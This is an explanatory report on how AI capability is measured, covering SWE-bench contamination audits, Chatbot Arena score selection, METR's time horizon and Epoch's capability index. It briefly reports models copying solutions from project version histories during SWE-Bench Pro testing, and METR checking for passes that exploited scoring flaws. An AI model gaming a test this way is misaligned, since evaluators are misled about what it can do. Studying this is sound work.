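Programming benchmarks are especially vulnerable to inflated scores because their tasks come from public software projects that AI developers also use for training. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turned resolved bug reports from 12 Python projects into tasks. A model receives the report and the old code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. The project's maintainers might still reject a fix that passes. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of these tasks and released the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

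Before OpenAI gave up the benchmark in February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, the company audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

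Such faults push scores down. Together with the remaining 5.1%, which had other faults, they affected 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score 83.6%. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which the company took as a sign of contamination. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't include, and the model's reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced it.

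OpenAI then looked for signs of exposure in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the description, official fix and tests for each task, and had it question the other models for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID.

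This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't say how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a different group of models. Human experts revealed each task description to the model piece by piece and watched for details it couldn't have got from the prompt. Every model showed signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled specifics of the fix or the tests.

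Chen and colleagues also measured how much familiarity with the software projects contributed to scores. They disguised each project by renaming its files and functions, reordering its code and rewriting some of it without changing what it did, and they reworded the bug reports.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 most exposed tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |
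| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in pass rate. On 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, disguising the tasks didn't change that model's pass rate, which suggests that disguised tasks aren't harder in themselves. This check is weak because the model solved only 19 of the 110, so a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks.

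These drops probably overstate the effect of memorized solutions, because models also seem to know these projects unusually well. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2025 finding by Liang and colleagues that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files from outside it. A programmer who has used a library for years also finds bugs in it faster than in an unfamiliar one, and that is a real ability for anyone who works with the library.

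*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed the tasks that a model had probably seen. It first tested whether the model could complete rare, distinctive snippets of a project's code, as a sign that the project was in its training data. It then checked whether the official fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. For most of the leading submissions, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. The top ten submissions' scores fell by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms, and their order stayed the same apart from two ties.

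Part of even this drop is due to difficulty rather than exposure, because the remaining tasks are harder on average. Tasks that take a person one to four hours make up 14% of them, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. The leading submission fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, but it would have fallen to 76.3% even if it had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty. For the submission with the largest drop, from 70.4% to 62.1%, the same calculation gives 67.3%. So exposure may account for roughly two to five points of these scores.

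Developers have begun to correct for exposure themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench variants for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged problems from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

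### Chatbot Arena and the best of many scores

Users of Chatbot Arena keep asking new questions, so memorizing old answers does little to raise a model's score. Developers could still choose which of their scores to publish.

Suppose a developer enters several equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 1200. Each version gets a limited number of votes, so its measured score contains a random error. Suppose this error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about the same as the noise in the experiment with two identical copies. On average, the highest measured score will then be as follows.

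| Versions tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 1200 | 1206 | 1212 | 1215 | 1220 | 1222 |

A developer who tests 27 versions and publishes the best score gains about 20 points. Publishing the best of several runs of a single model also raises the score. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists the results of repeated runs of one model on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The scores ranged from 56.7% to 80.0% and averaged about 70%, so reporting only the best run would have added about ten points.

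Real versions differ in quality, which makes choosing among them more valuable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports entering two versions of another model that had both looked strong in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although the paper's summary of that section gives about 100 points for only ten versions.

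LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this, objecting that the simulated gains depend on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis found that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and that the advantage shrinks toward zero as new votes come in after release. By the arithmetic behind the table, LMArena's gain of 11 points from 50 equally good versions implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, while the researchers' gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires about 27.

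LMArena seems right that luck alone gives a small and temporary advantage. The rest of the gain comes from real differences between versions, and LMArena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But "best" here means best at winning Arena votes. Fine-tuning on Arena data more than doubled scores on ArenaHard but brought little benefit elsewhere. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena scores across ordinary models, but they may not once a developer trains for ArenaHard.

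The two sides also disagree about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private tests by academic labs between January and March 2025, whereas LMArena says that any developer could run them and that it had published the policy in March 2024. Both sides have a stake, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. LMArena agreed that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will label the score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The researchers had asked the site to go further and permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

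### Inflation compared with real progress

The evidence mostly supports the view that, over several years, score inflation is usually small compared with real progress. ImageNet models improved at least as much on new photographs as on old ones, and the strongest models did as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. On SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues found that removing exposed tasks lowered scores by 42.5% for a model from 2023 but by only 5.2% for one from 2025. If those figures are right, the public scores understated relative progress. If the 2025 model's public score was double the 2023 model's, it would have solved more than three times as large a share of the unexposed tasks.

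The argument is much weaker over short periods and between close competitors. The last six points on SWE-bench Verified took six months to gain, and exposure may add two to five points. If a new model takes first place on Chatbot Arena by no more than the gap between the two identical copies, it may not be better at all.

Ranking models correctly doesn't show whether one has crossed a fixed threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework. For that purpose, inflated scores would make a model look riskier than it is. The broken tests were more dangerous because they could lower a capable model's score and make it look safe.

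## METR's time horizon

METR designed the time horizon to avoid two problems with benchmark scores. A score of 75% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show how large a job the model can handle, and once a test saturates, its scores can't be compared with those on its harder replacement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) places every task on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do it, so one chart can cover models that manage only a few seconds' work and models that manage several hours' worth.

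### How METR calculates it

For most of 2026 METR used 228 tasks from 79 families of similar tasks. Of the 228, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from HCAST (a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems) and five come from RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. A typical task gets about four attempts. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

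Next, a model with access to software tools attempts each task six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and staff look for passes that exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a curve to the model's results,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks from large families get less weight, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task, not 16 times. When t equals h, p is one half, which makes h the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other probability:

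p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 12 hours. For an 80% chance of success, the bracketed term is 0.25, so the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25, or 3 hours, if β is 1, and about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6. Two models with the same headline number can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not the model. Models usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

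### The trend and its revisions

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best, had a horizon of just under an hour. METR has since published two estimates of a faster doubling rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
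| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026, with longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The table exaggerates the acceleration because METR changed both the tasks and the range of models between estimates. For version 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. On the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days, so changing the tasks shortened it by a fifth. Version 1.1 gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, shorter than November's estimate of 3.6 months.

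The new tasks moved the estimates for older and newer models in opposite directions.

| Model | Horizon on original tasks, in minutes | Horizon in version 1.1, in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

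Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the original tasks and 61-fold in version 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It also changed the software that runs the tests. When it reran five models on the original tasks with the new software, their estimates changed by up to about 35% in either direction, partly by chance. All the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were very wide.

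Another revision, on March 3, 2026, removed a penalty for steep curves, a technique called regularization, from METR's fitting program. The penalty had mistakenly made every curve too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly fix the left side of its curve. Flattening that curve moves the point where it crosses 50% to the right, which lengthens the estimated horizon. For a weak model, the crossing moves to the left, which shortens the estimate. The error therefore made growth look slightly too fast.

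METR found that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This hardly affects the trend. The horizon in version 1.1 doubled about six and a half times from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and a 20% cut to the last value removes only a third of a doubling.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the scale

Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. After the March correction, its horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

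METR calculates these intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data many times and refitting the curve each time. Opus 4.6 failed few of the tasks, so some samples contained hardly any failures on long tasks. In those samples, the fitted curve stayed high and crossed 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite.

The 12-hour estimate also depended heavily on very easy tasks. With that horizon and a β of 1, the formula predicts that a model will fail a one-minute task about once in 700 attempts. Models fail easy tasks more often than that, and the fit accounts for those failures with a lower β, which flattens the whole curve. At a β of 0.6, the predicted failure rate is about one in 50. The curve with this β is close to the fit for Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. It gives a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, so more than a third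 of the curve's fall from 100% to zero lies beyond the longest tasks METR had.

In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry showed that better results can lower a model's 50% time horizon. When he replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could be steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

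Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. Reasonable choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same β for every model and gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by nearly five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' estimates changed by only 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 went from failing one of them every time to passing it every time, and improved greatly on three more. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimization problems, so the results are probably genuine.

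All these alternatives are inside the published interval, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. But people who share the chart usually quote the point estimate without the interval, and most of the reasonable changes he tried would have lowered that estimate.

By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart, the chart carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its ability. The time horizon alone could no longer establish whether the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR judged this unlikely, based on the earlier trend, some information from Anthropic and mistakes it saw the model make. On an open-ended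 research task, for example, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

### Equal multiples and unequal steps

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item response theory, a family of methods that estimate task difficulty and model ability together, and let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time.

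Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, a small gain in ability can move the horizon a long way. If 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, raising the pass rate on both from slightly under half to slightly over half moves the horizon from below 3 minutes to above 30. On METR's chart, going from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which requires a much larger improvement.

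The finding mostly concerns models of the GPT-4 era. The new method substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals. The flat stretch may also help explain why the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 changed so much when METR changed its tasks. Both versions had horizons of under ten minutes and are near the start of the trend since 2023.

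Nguyen and Fithian tested their two new statistical models by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Both did better than the shared-β version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The advantage came mainly from AI models in the middle of the capability range. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves were nearly the same, so the correction changes current estimates little.

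Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability score without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track a consistent ability to do these tasks, but the conversion of that ability into minutes and hours is weaker. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the nearly straight relationship found so far may not hold for longer tasks. A second flat stretch at, say, 30 to 100 hours would make a modest improvement in ability look huge.

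Their analysis also shows that repeated attempts at a task add less information than independent attempts would. If every attempt were independent, METR's curves would imply that a model gets the same result on all its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%, so more attempts at the same 228 tasks can't replace new tasks.

### Errors in the human times

METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest among the long tasks that test current models. In version 1.1, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had one.

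Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are therefore likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. To estimate the effect, he added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. Barry puts little weight on the exact figures, since adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

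Another correction, counting failed human attempts, moves the horizons in the other direction. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. But someone who gives up on a task after six hours has provided some evidence that it takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting such failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Nobody knows how far the two corrections cancel out.

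The trend is much less sensitive to these errors than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, including uncertainty from few attempts and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the slope would stay the same because every point on the chart would move by the same factor.

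Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. One possible error of this kind, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Another is that METR's guessed times for long tasks are consistently too long or too short, in which case it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, reports in a METR post that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem.

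### The objection to what people infer

Most of these statistical criticisms leave the growth intact. The main outside criticism is about what readers conclude from it. *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 essay by Nathan Witkin in the online AI publication Transformer, describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

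METR says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. One reason is that the contractors it timed come to each task as a new hire would, without knowing the project, and someone who works on that project every day would usually be faster. Another is that most jobs lack the clear instructions and checkable results of METR's tasks. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks.

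Time horizons also vary widely outside software. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. In some fields, human time is barely related to difficulty for models, so a horizon means little there. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on understanding videos and a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks as examples. Kwa also notes a puzzling result within software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it, even though higher-paid jobs presumably take people longer.

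Kwa also accepts that the choice of tasks may favor models. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. It also needs tasks that a program can grade, and developers can use any such task to train models by reinforcement learning. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on, which Kwa considers hard. Horizons could therefore be inflated even if no developer has seen METR's tasks.

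Even within software, a 50% horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that people can hand the model every shorter job. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR can't measure horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains. If 2% of those tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

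Doubling the horizon does not halve the human work either. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google measure on their own work.

Kwa argues that METR needed only the slope of the trend, and that errors in single estimates matter little when horizons range from seconds to hours. The robustness check supports this argument. But it applies to software and research tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't support the inference Witkin objects to, and METR doesn't claim that it does.

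### The November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks to extend the chart, and different kinds of tasks to find out how much the chart was missing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports results on both types of task.

On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, which would have been well into the old suite's unreliable range. The doubling time of about 3.6 months is plausible as a rough description of the previous two years. The horizon rose from one hour in early 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is nearly five doublings in about 20 months, or one about every four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same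 tasks.

Models did worse on tasks that depended on judgment and had slow feedback. In one test, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them clearly useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

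Training methods probably explain part of this difference. Reinforcement learning depends on quick scoring, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern, with faster progress on three metrics that all focus on programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

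The time horizon may therefore be narrowing to a measure of work that a program can check, much as GSM8K narrowed to school mathematics. The November results don't yet prove this. Models perform worse on METR's hard-to-score tasks, but they are improving on those too, and could be improving at the same rate from a later start. To find out, METR would have to give successive models the same hard-to-score tasks and compare how fast they improve with how fast the horizon grows.

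## Indexes that combine many benchmarks

METR extends its scale by writing longer tasks and paying people to attempt them. Combining existing benchmarks is a cheaper way to get a long scale. Each benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability, but these ranges overlap. Some models get middling scores on both an old benchmark and its harder replacement, and comparing those scores shows how much harder the replacement is.

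### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses this overlap to compute the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which adapts item response theory. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams. It normally works with single questions. ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item, because question-by-question results are often unavailable. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

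score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. A steep slope means that the questions are about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of capability.

Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

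| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, which is 0. Model B scores 88% on the same test, which puts it 2 units higher. B scores 27% on the new test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 3. Model C is 1 unit above the new test, at 4. A and C never took the same test, but on this scale C is 4 units above A and should score 98% on the old test.

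The example depends entirely on model B and the assumed slopes. For the real index, an algorithm estimates the slopes too, by finding the values that bring all the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with fewer than four scores. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

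### The weighted average

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on a set of tests. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others. ECI scores can shift slightly even for models with no new results, because Epoch fits all the data together. But an average compares models fairly only if every model takes every test, and it levels off as models approach the tests' maximum scores. The next table gives the scores that the formula predicts if all the models in the example, plus a stronger model D, take both tests.

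| Model | Capability | Old test | New test | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50.0% | 4.7% | 27.4% |
| B | 2 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
| C | 4 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% |
| D | 6 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 97.5% |

The models are equally far apart in capability, but the average rises by 30 points, then 28, then 12. Someone watching the average would think progress had slowed. Replacing the old test would make room for further gains, but the new averages would not be comparable with earlier ones unless the firm retested the older models.

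### The finding that progress sped up

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in how fast the best models' scores had risen since 2023. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, after which scores rose 1.95 times as fast as before, just under the factor of 2 they required to call a change an acceleration. Their caution was reasonable, because their procedure had an average false positive rate of 38% on simulated data with no acceleration.

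In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a stricter test on four metrics. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and checked which best predicted scores over the following six months.

| Metric | What it covers | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | about 40 varied benchmarks | yes |
| METR's time horizon | software and AI research tasks | yes |
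| Combined mathematics index | competition and research mathematics | yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | programming with five attempts and no outside tools | no |

On the three metrics where progress sped up, Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on an exact growth rate. Using data from September 2026, it estimated that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

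The three positive results are less independent than they look. The mathematics index and ECI share FrontierMath and other tests, and METR's tasks are all in software and research. WeirdML also tests programming, so subject alone can't explain why it shows no break. Epoch suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, but a break would also be hard to detect, since Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

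Epoch's scores are also consistent with causes other than reasoning. Among non-reasoning models, the highest score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5, not far below the pace of reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way, so measurement error may partly explain why the first rise was so small.

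### What one number leaves out

ECI predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine what ECI doesn't predict. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

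The first component captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so it seems to reflect general capability. The second gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

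This component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and Epoch had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models. But Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in individual benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, but cautions that comparing models released years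 apart inflates such correlations.

The difference affects how far the index can be trusted. In a contingent world, developers could keep improving the skills that benchmarks test while neglecting others, and ECI would keep rising. Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence that we live in such a world. A better test would be a benchmark of some unusual skill that developers haven't trained for, but outsiders rarely know which skills those are.

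### Who decides what counts as general

Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits, close to the original 0.55. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on just a few benchmarks, but refitting can't show the effect of skills that none of the benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch added 34 of them to build a separate cyber index.

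Epoch also publishes versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These versions can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than other skills over the long term, because Epoch scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

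Combining tests doesn't remove inflated scores either. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that major developers report with ones they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI says that developers of open-weight models may tune more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, ECI understates how far those models trail the best closed ones.

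### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has such equal steps, so claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on the chosen scale.

For example, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. On ECI, it was worth 5 points, compared with 24 points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

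The size of a step on ECI depends on the curve that Epoch assumes. On that curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 50% to 73% is one unit of capability, and so is a rise from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. On the straight line, the first rise is about one and a half times as large as the second. Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall trend, since even replacing ECI scores with simple ranks gives a similar result.

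The more serious problem is that designers write new benchmarks to separate the latest models, so the tests change along with the models. The fit can distinguish the two kinds of change only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same shape of curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. In the example with models B and C, suppose the new test's true slope was 2. B would then be half a unit below the test's difficulty and C half a unit above it, a gap of 1 unit. A fit that wrongly used a slope of 1 would estimate a gap of 2 units.

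Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the apparent acceleration. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models, and their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones, and scores start to rise faster near where the two sets meet. ECI and the time horizon could therefore be distorted in the same way, in which case their agreement would add little evidence that the acceleration is real. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no acceleration.

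Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer tests may really separate models more sharply, and the fit may have correctly accounted for that. Refitting the index with only older or only newer benchmarks would help, but Lewis didn't try it and expects the data would be too sparse.

### Bounded and unbounded metrics

The choice of scale can also determine whether weaker models appear to be catching up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms improve both developers' models, but the frontier model improves faster.

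Suppose a frontier model and a fixed-budget model each work through a task step by step, and each fails if it gets any step wrong. Both start with a 10% chance of error at each step. In each period, the frontier model's error rate falls by a factor of 100 and the fixed-budget model's by a factor of 10.

| Measure | Model | Start | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task | Frontier | 35% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
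| Success on a ten-step task | Fixed budget | 35% | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| Steps completed with 50% success | Frontier | 7 | 693 | about 69,300 |
| Steps completed with 50% success | Fixed budget | 7 | 69 | 693 |

For the same two models, the gap in success rates grows to almost 9 percentage points and then shrinks to 1, while the gap in task length keeps widening. Fogelson and colleagues get the same kind of result from METR's data, using a hypothetical model that follows the frontier trend more slowly from GPT-4 onward.

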